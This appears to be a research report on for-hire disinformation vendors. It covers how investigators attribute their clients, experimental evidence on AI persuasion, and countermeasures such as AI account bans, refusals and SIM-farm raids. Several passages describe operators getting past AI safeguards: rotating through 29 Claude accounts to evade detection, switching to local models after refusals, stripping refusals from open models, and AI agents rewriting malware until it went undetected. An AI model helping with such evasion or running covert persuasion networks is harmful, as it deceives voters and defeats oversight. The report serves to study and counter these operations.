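| Team Jorge | Reporters connected over 1,700 Twitter accounts to 21 campaigns | Tal Hanan's team, whom reporters met; he denies wrongdoing | Hanan gave no details of his clients | Not established |
| STOIC | Meta removed the accounts as one network | Meta and OpenAI both named the firm | Israel's diaspora ministry, according to The New York Times; the ministry denies it | Same allegation, same denial |
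| BlackCore in France | VIGINUM has "a high level of confidence" that four websites form one system | "Probably" an Israeli company | Nothing identifies a client | A foreign actor took part, at least indirectly; no finding about a state |
| BlackCore in Angola | The Citizen Lab has high confidence in two of five personas | BlackCore, highly likely | Unconfirmed | Government employees apparently took part; who ordered it is unknown |
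| LKM | One hosted installation connects about 70 sites | Anthropic "traced" it to the agency | One or more customers possible, none confirmed | No evidence of direction by a government |
| BBS in Malaysia | One platform managed about 1,000 accounts | "Clear links" to the company | No client named | No finding |
| Kenyan marketer | One template produced the posts | One person, real identity unknown | "Plausibly aligned" with the ruling coalition | No evidence of government involvement |
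| High Five in the Philippines | Matching comments and five TikTok channels | OpenAI "connected" it to Comm&Sense | No client named | No finding |

Investigators name or strongly suspect a firm in seven of the eight cases, but only two have a serious candidate for the client. Both candidates are governments, and in both cases the evidence came from inside the deal.

About a week after Meta and OpenAI exposed STOIC, The New York Times reported that the ministry had commissioned the firm's campaign and allocated about $2 million to it. The report relied on documents and on officials involved in the effort. Neither Meta nor OpenAI had named a client, though between them they could see the accounts and the drafts.

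In the Angolan case, researchers had one of BlackCore's internal reports. According to Antipov, one table recorded the date and link of each post, the groups where it should go next and the persona responsible. The Citizen Lab's researchers compared this material with existing accounts and pages, including an invented news outlet called Agita News. They could not identify BlackCore's staff or the trainees. They also could not confirm directly that the course had taken place, but the match was good enough for them to judge it highly likely.

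Even so, training a government's employees does not prove that the government paid. The government is the obvious candidate, but the ruling party or a friendly company could have bought the course. Maka Angola's *Uíge* (2026), an article about Angola's political police, argues that VIGINUM's findings there "demand answers", but notes that VIGINUM could not identify who sponsored the 48 accounts praising the government.

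Anthropic got further in identifying the client for some of the state operations in its September report. It linked a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence, partly because the operator's standing instructions to Claude named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work. In three Iranian operations, the users hid their locations behind VPNs but named their institutions in conversation. A propaganda office is both operator and client, so an employee who names it identifies both, whereas a vendor's employee may not know who the client is.

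### What 318 articles can show

LKM's network is a useful test of how much researchers can infer from what an operation publishes. Of its 8,913 articles, 318 (3.6%) concerned the Democratic Republic of Congo. Whether that is a lot depends on the comparison. It is about seven times the 46 or so articles the DRC would have received if the network had covered the world's roughly 195 countries equally. But the DRC was one of the network's four main targets, and 318 is about a seventh of the 2,230 or so it would have received if the network had divided its articles equally among those four.

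The count is also weak evidence of spending. When people had to write such articles, 318 of them implied a budget, but AI text for that many would have cost about $32 even at ten cents an article. A client's whole order could be a small share of the network's output. If a client had bought only the burst of 11 September 2025, which put one article on each of 70 sites, its order would make up 0.8% of the total.

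At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | What supports it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| A paying client | The articles typically backed the Congolese government, and most of the network's early fake followers had ties to the country | Talking points that the operators pasted into Claude, progress reports for a customer, LKM's invoices |
| Search traffic | The operators wrote to raise the sites' search rankings, and the conflict with Rwanda was in the news | Whether the articles followed public interest, whether other wars got similar treatment, and what the sites earned from advertising |
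| A demonstration for buyers | The Congolese page was the network's most popular account in its first weeks | Links to the page in sales pitches, and a drop in output once buyers had seen it |

VIGINUM's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, told Pédech that foreign opportunists increasingly spread sensational political content for profit, which makes the search-traffic explanation more plausible. But a publisher that only wants clicks has no need to favour one government or to give its pages fake Congolese followers.

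A paying client therefore seems the best explanation of the Congolese material, but only narrowly, because a vendor hoping to attract such a client would also favour one side. The slant also doesn't identify any client. According to Anthropic, the articles focused on regional mineral deals and tensions with Rwanda, and a mining company might want the same coverage as a ministry.

Outsiders could do some of this testing. Anthropic makes the full list of sites available separately, so a researcher could count the Congolese articles by week, using archived copies where needed, and look for others that took Rwanda's side. Similar numbers on each side would weaken the case for a single client. Only Anthropic can check the prompts, and obtaining the invoices would probably require a French court order.

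### Inferences that go wrong

Without such records, people tend to infer the client from who benefits. In a question to the French government, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Ingérences étrangères lors des élections municipales*, François Piquemal, one of the smeared candidates, said press articles had shown that the interference came from the Israeli far right, close to ELNET and BlackCore. But VIGINUM found only that fake accounts had shared ELNET's posts, and it could not identify a client.

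The same reasoning would suggest a different client for an earlier part of the operation. In October 2025, staff and politicians of the far-right National Rally received threatening WhatsApp messages signed "Forsane Alizza", the name of a dissolved Islamist group. A few days later, 39 fake accounts posted links to the group's supposed website under a National Rally politician's post. VIGINUM ties that website to the operation that smeared Piquemal's party. Someone who knew only about the threats might have suspected the National Rally's opponents, whereas the smears would suggest a supporter of the party.

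People who benefit from a campaign may have nothing to do with it. The one-man operation in Bangladesh consistently promoted the Awami League, but Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or paid for it. A careful operator can also hide who benefits. The UAE campaign's operator ghost-wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council and made sure neither speech mentioned the UAE.

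Ideological consistency is slightly better evidence, because a network that pushes one line for years probably has one sponsor or a few like-minded ones. It may also have no sponsor, only operators with strong opinions. In the French case, a TikTok account posted English videos about terrorist attacks in Europe in the months to June 2025, using hashtags that pro-Israel circles promoted, and later posed as a Catholic nationalist movement. The earlier posts may reflect a previous owner's politics, because the operators could have bought the account, as VIGINUM thinks they probably did with one of their Facebook pages.

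Vendors can also work against their own earlier clients. Antipov reports that the Citizen Lab thinks BlackCore was probably responsible for an Israeli network that Meta described in August, whose operators called their method "Mother-Child". If this is the network that attacked Angola's government, BlackCore attacked a government whose employees it had trained. An analyst who grouped accounts by ideology would have attributed the two campaigns to different operators.

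Language and working hours help more with finding the operator than the client. During Tal Hanan's sales presentation, his computer jumped between time zones and showed a traffic camera in Lithuania, and OCCRP found that his phone numbers came from Indonesia, Ukraine, the United States and Israel. Even an accurate time zone doesn't identify a single country, since Israel shares its winter time with Egypt, Finland, South Africa and Ukraine. Posting times may not show when people work if software does the posting. The operator in Bangladesh, for example, had a script that queued videos on YouTube a month or more ahead.

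Language models have weakened the linguistic clues as well. Anthropic describes a user aligned with the Chinese government who spoke no Arabic and used Claude to approach people in Syria in the regional dialect. Mistakes are still informative, such as the Russian word for a traffic light in the Burke Institute's article on Germany, but fluent text no longer rules anyone out. A vendor's location doesn't show where its client is, because an office in Tel Aviv can take work from any continent.

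In its section on hacking, Anthropic writes that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", which undercuts the remaining shortcut of inferring identity from skill. A politically motivated hacker with stolen keys, a criminal group and a Russian espionage operator had each attacked many victims in ways that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

The same seems true of producing influence operations. The operator in Bangladesh worked alone and generated at least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines. One person also ran the UAE campaign, which included about 300 fake accounts, an organisation that copied a real Swiss one, and files on 18 members of the European Parliament.

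It applies less well to distribution. A language model cannot give an operator airtime on a national broadcaster. Anthropic found that material reached the widest genuine audience when state media carried it, and regular access to such outlets is still a sign of official backing.

But skill was a poor guide to the client even before AI. Anyone with several million euros could try to hire Team Jorge's hackers, so a skilful campaign showed mainly that the client could afford a good vendor. Crude work did not rule out a state, because governments hire bad contractors too. Anthropic suggests that intent now distinguishes state hackers from criminals, since the two have similar abilities. This helps little with influence operations, because investigators mostly infer intent by asking who benefits from the content.

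### Whether the vendor's name is enough

People who work to stop campaigns can reasonably argue that they do not need to know who the client is. Dhiver told Pédech that neither VIGINUM nor the French network of election authorities can order a platform to remove anything. They report fake accounts that break the platform's own rules, and the platform decides whether to remove them. She credits this cooperation and public exposure with limiting the four foreign operations around the municipal elections. None of this required identifying a client, and waiting to identify one would have been useless, because the client, if there was one, was still unknown six months after the vote. Removing a vendor with several customers also disrupts campaigns that investigators have not discovered.

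The opposing view is that exposing vendors does not reduce demand for their work. *The Influence-Cybercrime Nexus* (Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir, 2026), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, makes a version of this argument. It deals mainly with criminals who supply states with servers, SIM cards and payment channels. These contractors deliberately keep their distance from the states they serve, and a client who loses one can buy the same service from another. Sanctions and prosecutions depend on knowing who is responsible, and the paper cites an EU report which found that 65% of the foreign manipulation it detected could not be attributed. Vendors can also re-emerge under new names, as Meta reports surveillance companies have done after sanctions or lawsuits.

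The 65% figure only partly supports the argument because it covers attribution in general, including operations that states run themselves. Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir want governments to attack the infrastructure that many operations share; they do not conclude that investigators should concentrate on finding clients.

Identifying the client doesn't always reduce demand. Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir list the Social Design Agency as a Kremlin contractor, yet Meta still finds new campaigns by the people behind Doppelganger. A government that expects no punishment can carry on after exposure. A mayoral candidate or a company could lose an election, customers or a court case, so naming the client matters most when the client answers to voters or courts.

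Identifying only the vendor also harms people who may have done nothing wrong. As long as the client is unknown, the pro-Israel groups that Piquemal suspects can't easily clear their names, and he can't find out whether he is right. The vendor's name is enough to remove accounts, and often more than is needed, but punishing whoever ordered the smears or informing voters about who tried to deceive them requires the client's name.

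### Records that would settle a case

In May, French intelligence agencies were investigating who had commissioned the campaign, according to two sources in a Reuters story carried by Aaj News, *France probes whether Israeli firm BlackCore interfered in local elections, sources say*. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu later said that France had asked Israel to help find the people behind it, according to Stargardter (2026), *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes*. Israel's cooperation would matter a great deal, because a vendor's contracts and bank statements are likely to be in the vendor's own country.

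A signed contract would be the most direct evidence, though the name on it may be an intermediary's. A proposal is much weaker, since a vendor can write one for a customer who never replies. References to a contract are only a lead. In an operation aligned with the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, Anthropic saw users repeat "per our contract" and send drafts to a committee for approval. At least four of the users worked for official outlets of the group's political wing. Anthropic thought the users were probably tasked centrally but could not verify how much central control there was.

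Payments are harder to explain away. To identify the client, investigators have to trace the money back through every agency to the person or organisation that nobody else reimbursed. Cryptocurrency can prevent this, as it did for most of the NATO centre's payments.

Witnesses can supply details that documents lack, but they have their own motives. A former employee may have a grudge, and a vendor facing charges may name a famous client in exchange for leniency. The reporting on STOIC is relatively strong because officials and documents pointed to the same ministry.

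The best evidence would be a contract, a payment that matches its amount and date, and messages in which the client approved drafts or asked for changes. Without the messages, a client invoiced for "digital communications" can say they ordered ordinary marketing, and some would be telling the truth. Investigators would know who paid, but would still have to show that the client knew about the fake accounts.

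## Whether bought influence reaches and persuades people

A contract and a matching payment would show that a client bought an influence operation, but not that it worked, and "worked" can mean several things. A vendor produces output, such as posts, articles and fake accounts, and some of it reaches real people. It may persuade some of them, and if it persuades enough, it may have a political effect by changing votes or policy.

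Vendors mostly report output and reach. Trolling Stone, the campaign defending an accused cult leader in Argentina, had daily progress updates, and BBS's dashboards in Malaysia showed counts of likes and views. Some vendors also claim to have won elections. None of the leaked pitches and progress reports seems to contain a measurement of persuasion. To measure it, a vendor would have to survey people who saw the campaign and similar people who did not, and it has little reason to pay for a study that might show the client's money was wasted.

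### How far the for-hire cases spread

Anthropic and OpenAI have used the six-category Breakout Scale to rate the reach of several operations that were, or appeared to be, for hire. The table also includes Rybar, which was drawing up offers to clients.

| Operation | Output | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan marketer | Tweets in batches of 50 | One |
| LKM | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites, and more than 250 fake accounts on X | Two |
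| BBS | About 1,000 fake accounts on X and a news site | Two |
| Rybar | Posts in several languages, many from accounts with tens of thousands of followers | Top end of Three |
| Trolling Stone | Six Facebook Pages, batches of comments, some articles in news outlets | Low end of Four |
| Bogus Bylines | Almost 100 articles under seven invented names, and batches of comments | Four for the articles, Two for the comments |

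The ratings have little to do with volume. LKM published thousands of articles and stayed in Category Two. Trolling Stone's Facebook Pages typically had a few hundred followers, its posts got single-digit engagement, and most of its comments appeared under articles the operators had also produced. It reached Category Four because regional news sites in Argentina ran some of its articles. The Russian operation behind the invented academic Manuel Godsin also got a low Four. One of its Facebook Pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none, but African news sites published his articles.

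This kind of rating records an operation's best placement and is a poor guide to its total audience. Nobody has published how many people read the Argentine articles. If the operators simply paid for the space, the operation got its rating of Four more by buying placement than by breaking out.

Even operations with plenty of staff often reach few people. OpenAI's investigators looked for the results of the Chinese law enforcement campaign against Sanae Takaichi and found YouTube videos with at most four views and a meme on the art site Pixiv with 108. According to the operation's own status report, platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

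Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who helped run a project monitoring the 2020 American election, warns against treating effort as evidence of impact. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) cites six networks from 2022 that posted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) received no likes. People can read a tweet without liking it, so the figure does not mean that nobody saw them, but an advertiser would probably consider it a poor result.

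### One prompt, six posts

OpenAI's account of Rybar includes something close to a natural experiment on how distribution affects reach. One user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One tweet, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the tweets.

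That seems right, but follower counts don't explain everything. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, but its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views, or three to four times as many per follower. Better timing, better wording or X's recommendation system could explain the rest.

This was also far from a controlled test. The operators chose which account posted which text and may have given the best one to the largest account. The six texts were not identical, and there was no human-written tweet to compare them with. Some of the views could be fake, since views on X are cheap to buy. To isolate the effect of the account, a researcher would have to assign texts to accounts at random and repeat this over many batches.

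Even so, the result fits the market's prices, in which an established account costs far more than the text it posts.

### What people do when they have to listen

Experiments on persuasion remove the problem of distribution. The researchers recruit people, usually pay them, and put the message in front of them.

The largest of these studies is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments with 76,977 participants, they tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and compared people's views with those of a control group. More than a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. A model's computing power mattered less. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in the *Nature* commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*,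 put the gain at about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in it. A vendor therefore doesn't need the best model. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which would matter less to a vendor than to most users.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. A fourth experiment covered a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. According to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, the American presidential experiment had more than 2,000 participants, and about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on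 a 100-point scale. This is more than video advertisements typically achieve. About a third of the effect in Lin and colleagues' experiments remained after more than a month.

However, people can move on a preference scale without changing their vote. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 out of 100 on Harris will still vote for Trump. Nature Asia's (2025) press summary of the work also cautioned that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them and that the effects might not carry over to real politics.

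Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested behaviour as well as opinion in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) by asking British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, and the conversations lasted about seven minutes. People who had talked with a persuasive model were more likely to sign than people who had talked about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

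The models that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. They changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and affected signing mainly among people who did. The same technology may therefore be more useful to a client who wants to turn out existing supporters than to one who wants to convert opponents, although signing a petition takes much less effort than voting.

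In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), frontier models also beat expert human persuaders who had prepared and had incentives to win. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), whose first experiment had 12,988 participants, the chatbots' safeguards never stopped them from arguing the side they were given. This was open political argument, which is legal and which many people would want a model to help with, so the result shows little about how models respond to requests to run fake accounts.

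Most vendors, though, publish articles and short comments rather than hold conversations with voters. An early experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Josh Goldstein and colleagues, 2024), tested articles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the result for 8,221 people as a gain of 21.2 percentage points for text written with AI, against 23 points for real covert propaganda. The AI text was nearly as persuasive as the professionals' work, even though the model was far weaker than today's.

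### A real propaganda site that adopted AI

The best study of AI in an actual propaganda outlet, *Generative propaganda* (Wack and colleagues, 2025), examined a website with ties to Russia before and after it began using generative AI. The outlet produced more disinformation afterwards and covered a broader range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

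The study provides strong evidence about output because the researchers compared the same outlet over time. The persuasion result comes from people the researchers asked to read the articles, so it does not show how many ordinary readers the site had or whether the articles changed their minds. The operators produced more text for the same effort without lowering its quality, which is what a vendor paid by the article would want.

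### Why laboratory and field results differ

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared laboratory and ordinary use with the same people. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups.

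For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Two other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income. The eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, those effects would have been one percentage point and 21 points.

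After five weeks, only a third of participants had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income, so the researchers added economic news stories and topic suggestions to the service for everyone. By the end, 40% still had not encountered the quiet argument about basic income.

But missing the message explains only part of the gap. Being in the quiet group raised the share of people who heard the argument by 51 percentage points, so Velez and colleagues estimate that those who heard it moved by about 0.068 standard deviations. That is twice 0.034 but only a fifth of 0.36, so a factor of two in the roughly tenfold gap comes from people who never heard the argument, and a factor of about five from its weaker effect on those who did. A typical quiet conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Time probably mattered too, since people who'd had an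 opening for the argument in the last 24 hours seemed to move more, though the researchers warn against treating that comparison as causal.

So the large laboratory effects and the weak field results can both be right. A persuasive conversation changes minds, but people rarely have one unless somebody pays them to. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a message's impact depends on how many people it reaches as well as its effect on each of them. Reach also varies far more than the effect on each person. In the petition experiments, the best of eight persuasion strategies gained 23.7 percentage points and the worst 16.2, a ratio of about 1.5. The most viewed Rybar tweet had 2,600 times as many views as the least viewed.

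Unlike a chatbot company, a vendor has no product that people open every day, so it has to win attention from strangers. But its personas can go where people are already arguing about politics, without waiting for the subject to come up. The people in those arguments tend to be the most politically engaged, and Velez and colleagues note that their views are usually the hardest to change.

The 100 personas that Anthropic found in 2025 had engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, which allows a rough estimate of how many people they persuaded. Suppose they engaged with 30,000 accounts and one in 20 had an exchange as long and serious as the ones in the laboratory, for a total of 1,500 conversations. If each had the full 21-point effect, the personas would have won about 315 supporters. If a third of the effect lasted a month, about 105 would have remained. The vendor was running at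 least four campaigns in different countries, so each client would have had perhaps 25 supporters after a month.

This favors the vendor, because the 21 points came from paid participants discussing a policy that few Americans have firm views on. A result of this size could decide a village council seat but not a presidential election.

### Changing the subject

Some operators may not be trying to persuade anyone. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University have measured how far a Russian campaign, Storm-1516, changed what people talked about. They followed 11 invented stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and his wife. They explain their method in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), an interview about their new paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The campaign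 planted each story online and then used influencers to push it until real people repeated it.

The stories were easy to trace because they contained unusual words. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the campaign claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on the company's jewellery. The researchers measured the share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy that also contained the story's unusual word, for several weeks before and after each story appeared. In the week after its launch, a story accounted for an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy.

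This is the best field evidence that a covert campaign can get real attention. Because mentions started near zero, the rise is hard to attribute to anything else. However, a word count also includes the campaign's own accounts and people who mention a story to mock or debunk it. The 11 stories were well documented, so the average might be lower if it included stories that faded unnoticed. The study measured changes in the conversation, which Linvill says were the campaign's aim, but it did not measure beliefs or votes.

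Storm-1516 also has resources that an ordinary vendor lacks, including a ready supply of influencers whose followers want to believe the stories. The African campaigns that Cornelissen and colleagues describe buy similar support from influencers, but nobody seems to have done an equivalent count for those campaigns.

Practitioners have similar aims. For a working paper also called *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed people in Taiwan and India, including Indian political consultants. The Indian creators wanted to persuade people more than to deceive them, and they often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. In Taiwan, people working against propaganda saw deception as one part of a wider effort to make certain views look more common than they were. In both places AI mainly saved effort, for instance in working across languages.

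If a campaign aims to make a view look popular, measuring whether an article changes someone's opinion doesn't show whether the campaign worked. Fifty identical comments under a news story might not change any reader's mind about the issue but still convince a local politician that voters are angry. There is much less evidence on this effect than on changes in readers' opinions, and the published experiments don't establish whether it occurs.

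### The case for worrying more about autonomous networks

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026), DiResta argues that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether these campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question. She begins with cases from Anthropic's September report. Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to produce articles in bulk. Both cases show propagandists getting more work done, but greater output doesn't necessarily bring more readers.

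The evidence so far supports her caution about persuasion. But most of it comes from operations in which people used AI to write faster and then distributed the text in the old way. The argument for greater worry is that AI agents, which can operate software and complete tasks on their own, could take over distribution as well.

American officials and security researchers have described early examples of autonomous AI influence campaigns to The New York Times. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reports that Iran, China and groups in Israel used freely downloadable Chinese models to run hundreds of agents. With little human involvement, the agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated the messages. The article's summary calls the campaigns crude, but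 it also says that Israeli firms were involved, so the method may already be part of the commercial trade.

A better version would be worrying because the experiments found large effects from conversation, which has until now been too expensive to use at scale. AI agents could hold long, patient arguments with 100,000 voters, which a vendor's human staff can't do. They could also remember each person, keep a persona consistent for months, and drop the approaches that fail. They could answer one another convincingly enough that a newcomer to a local Facebook group would think everyone there agreed. My rough estimate of 25 supporters per client assumes 1,500 conversations and would grow in proportion to that number.

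But the number of conversations is the weak point in this argument. People still have to reply, and they already have plenty to read. Each persona also needs an account that isn't taken down. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that authentication and verification systems still limit access to platforms and will probably tighten. In the study by Velez and colleagues, even people whose chatbot argued with them subtly were more likely to think it was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it.

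Autonomous networks seem most likely to matter first in small communities, where a few dozen personas could dominate a discussion and the authorities aren't looking. National elections are harder to influence because large audiences are expensive to reach and opponents respond.

### What would show an effect on votes or policy

An experiment on votes would need a very large sample. Velez and colleagues estimated a one-point effect on their ballot-style question from 2,566 people, with a standard error of 1.36 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point effect, they would have needed a standard error of about 0.36 points, which requires about 37,000 people. Repeated exposure is even harder to study. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week, but concluded that testing whether many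 exposures add up would take an unrealistic number of participants. Researchers also can't ethically run a covert smear campaign on real voters.

A vendor's own records could be a substitute. Suppose a vendor had campaigned in a randomly chosen half of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies and researchers later obtained the list. If the change in a party's vote share ordinarily varies by about five points between constituencies, comparing the two halves would reliably detect only an effect of about two points or more. In reality, a vendor would choose close contests or places where its client was already gaining, so researchers would have to separate the campaign's effect from the reasons for choosing those places.

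Platforms have better data, including which accounts saw a network's posts and when the network was removed. If a platform removed a campaign halfway through an election, researchers could compare people who would otherwise have seen more of it with similar people who would not have, provided they also had survey answers or voting records for both groups. No such study of a for-hire campaign seems to have been published.

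An effect on policy may be easier to prove, because it can depend on one official instead of thousands of voters. The evidence would be a briefing note, an email or testimony showing that the official relied on the planted material, together with a decision they had not already planned. A public reaction is weaker evidence, since politicians often cite stories that support positions they already hold. The Polish politician's proposal that helped earn Dark Clark its Category Five rating shows that the material reached him, but he might have made the proposal without it.

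## What countermeasures do to the market

Nobody has measured how many votes a paid disinformation campaign changes, so the number of votes a countermeasure protects is also unknown. Researchers can more easily study whether a countermeasure raises vendors' costs, delays their work, drives away their customers or puts them out of business. Even that evidence is limited, because vendors don't publish their accounts and most countermeasures are recent.

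### Bans, refusals and shared indicators

An AI company can act against a vendor in two ways. Its model can refuse a request, and its staff can close the account.

The best-documented refusal did not stop the campaign. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT declined to help with a six-part plan against Sanae Takaichi, which included sending complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents and stirring up anger about American tariffs. About two weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report that covered every part except the positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia, where Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights.

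The refusal may have lowered the quality of the operators' work. Their first hashtag, meaning roughly "right-wing symbiont", was awkward Japanese, and in November accounts started using a more idiomatic version. A good language model would probably have caught the problem at the start. But the operators had Chinese models on their own computers, and it isn't clear from the published evidence whether ChatGPT would have done better. The platforms seem to have done more damage by removing almost 200 of the operation's accounts, a loss the operators had little reason to invent.

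Refusals can matter more when the request would harm a particular person. In the Central African Republic, the media coordinator whom Anthropic linked to Politology asked Claude to name real people as militants in order to draw the security forces' attention to them. Claude refused, and the user continued the propaganda with anonymously sourced stories instead. Claude did not write the accusations, which could have got someone arrested or killed.

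Another weakness of bans is that accounts are easy to replace. The pro-Awami League operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and detection. The operator produced at least 1,500 headlines at 15 a run, which took at least 100 runs, or an average of three or four per account. Closing any one account would have done little to disrupt the work. Anthropic expects the operator to try again and has built detection around the operator's behaviour, which is much harder to change than an email address.

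A ban can also send a vendor to a competing AI provider. Without OpenAI's tip to Anthropic, the Kenyan marketer could have kept working on Claude after losing ChatGPT. A single ban may not stop an operation for long either, since some of the A2Z accounts were posting again about two months after OpenAI's ban, with text from another source.

Companies also share indicators, such as domains and account names, so that others can find the same operation. LKM's shared deployment identifier is a useful one because it links about 70 sites. But indicators become outdated when operators can easily replace them. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. That was hacking, and nobody has published a case of an influence operation that repairs itself so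 thoroughly, but a vendor could replace an exposed news site in much the same way.

Openly available models weaken all three measures. A vendor that runs one on its own computers can remove the model's refusals, has no account to lose and leaves no prompts for investigators to read. The autonomous campaigns that American officials described to The New York Times ran on Chinese models of this kind. AI companies also face a trade-off, because more reliable bans give careful vendors more reason to leave, and nobody sees their drafts once they do.

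Bans still seem worthwhile because they cause some delay and many vendors are not careful. Even a vendor with its own model needs accounts on Facebook or X, which it has to buy or make.

### Raising the price of fake accounts

In August 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, adopted a rule against fake reviews that also covers fake followers, likes and views. The rule took effect that October. Sellers break it if they know, or should know, that the engagement is fake and that customers could use it to exaggerate their influence for a commercial purpose. Buyers break it only if they misrepresent themselves for a commercial purpose. The rule therefore probably covers a company that sells likes to anyone, but it may not cover a politician who buys likes for a speech.

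The FTC had already dealt with one seller under older law. Devumi, an American company that sold fake followers to celebrities and businesses, closed after The New York Times exposed it in 2018. The next year its owner accepted an order that banned him from the trade. But buyers can easily go elsewhere. Most of the vendors that the NATO centre in Riga used in 2019 were Russian, and the centre was still buying fake engagement cheaply in late 2025, a year after the new rule took effect. These tests are weak evidence of whether the rule deters American sellers.

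Making account verification more expensive would affect foreign vendors too, because they all need phone numbers. The estimate earlier in this report for a small network of 278 accounts used American verification codes at $0.26 each. If those codes cost as much as Japanese ones ($4.93), and one in ten still failed, the network would need about 309 codes, and verification would cost about $1,520 instead of $80. The total for the AI-written version would rise from about $1,640 to $3,080. A vendor that controlled its own numbers and used each for five accounts would pay only about a fifth of the extra cost.

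The increase hardly matters to an expensive vendor. Verifying 30,000 profiles, the number Team Jorge claimed to run, would cost about $164,000 at the Japanese price and the same failure rate, less than 3% of the €6 million that Hanan wanted for the Chad job. Higher verification costs would therefore mostly hurt cheap vendors, whose clients pay a few hundred dollars to flood a comment section.

Japan's photo identification rule, which helps keep prices high there, also applies to whistleblowers and people hiding from violent partners. Police can instead go after bulk suppliers. In October 2025 Europol announced that officers in Latvia and other countries had shut down a service that rented out phone numbers from about 40,000 active SIM cards. It estimated that customers had used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts. At eight cents each, the average price for a Meta account,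 that many verification codes would have sold for nearly $4 million.

In 2025 the British government proposed a similar measure, which would make it an offence to possess or supply "SIM farms" (devices that hold many SIM cards at once) without a good reason. These measures don't affect ordinary phone users. They should raise the prices or reduce the stocks recorded in the Cambridge index. Because the index is public and updated daily, researchers can compare prices before and after each raid, which probably makes this the easiest countermeasure to evaluate.

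### Sanctions, seizures and prosecutions

The Social Design Agency has faced more official action than any other disinformation contractor. The EU sanctioned it in July 2023, the United States in March 2024 and Britain in October 2024. In September 2024, American prosecutors seized 32 internet domains used by the Doppelganger campaign. Meta still finds new campaigns by Doppelganger's operators.

Sanctions freeze a company's assets and stop Western banks and businesses from dealing with it. They do little to a Moscow contractor such as the Social Design Agency, whose customer is the Russian state, though they may make servers and advertising harder to buy. They would do much more harm to a company with ordinary Western customers. An advertising agency in Paris or a technology company in Istanbul could lose its bank account, its cloud hosting and most of its legitimate clients in the same week.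 Governments have mostly sanctioned vendors that are hard to hurt, so the Social Design Agency's survival is poor evidence of what sanctions would do to a commercial vendor.

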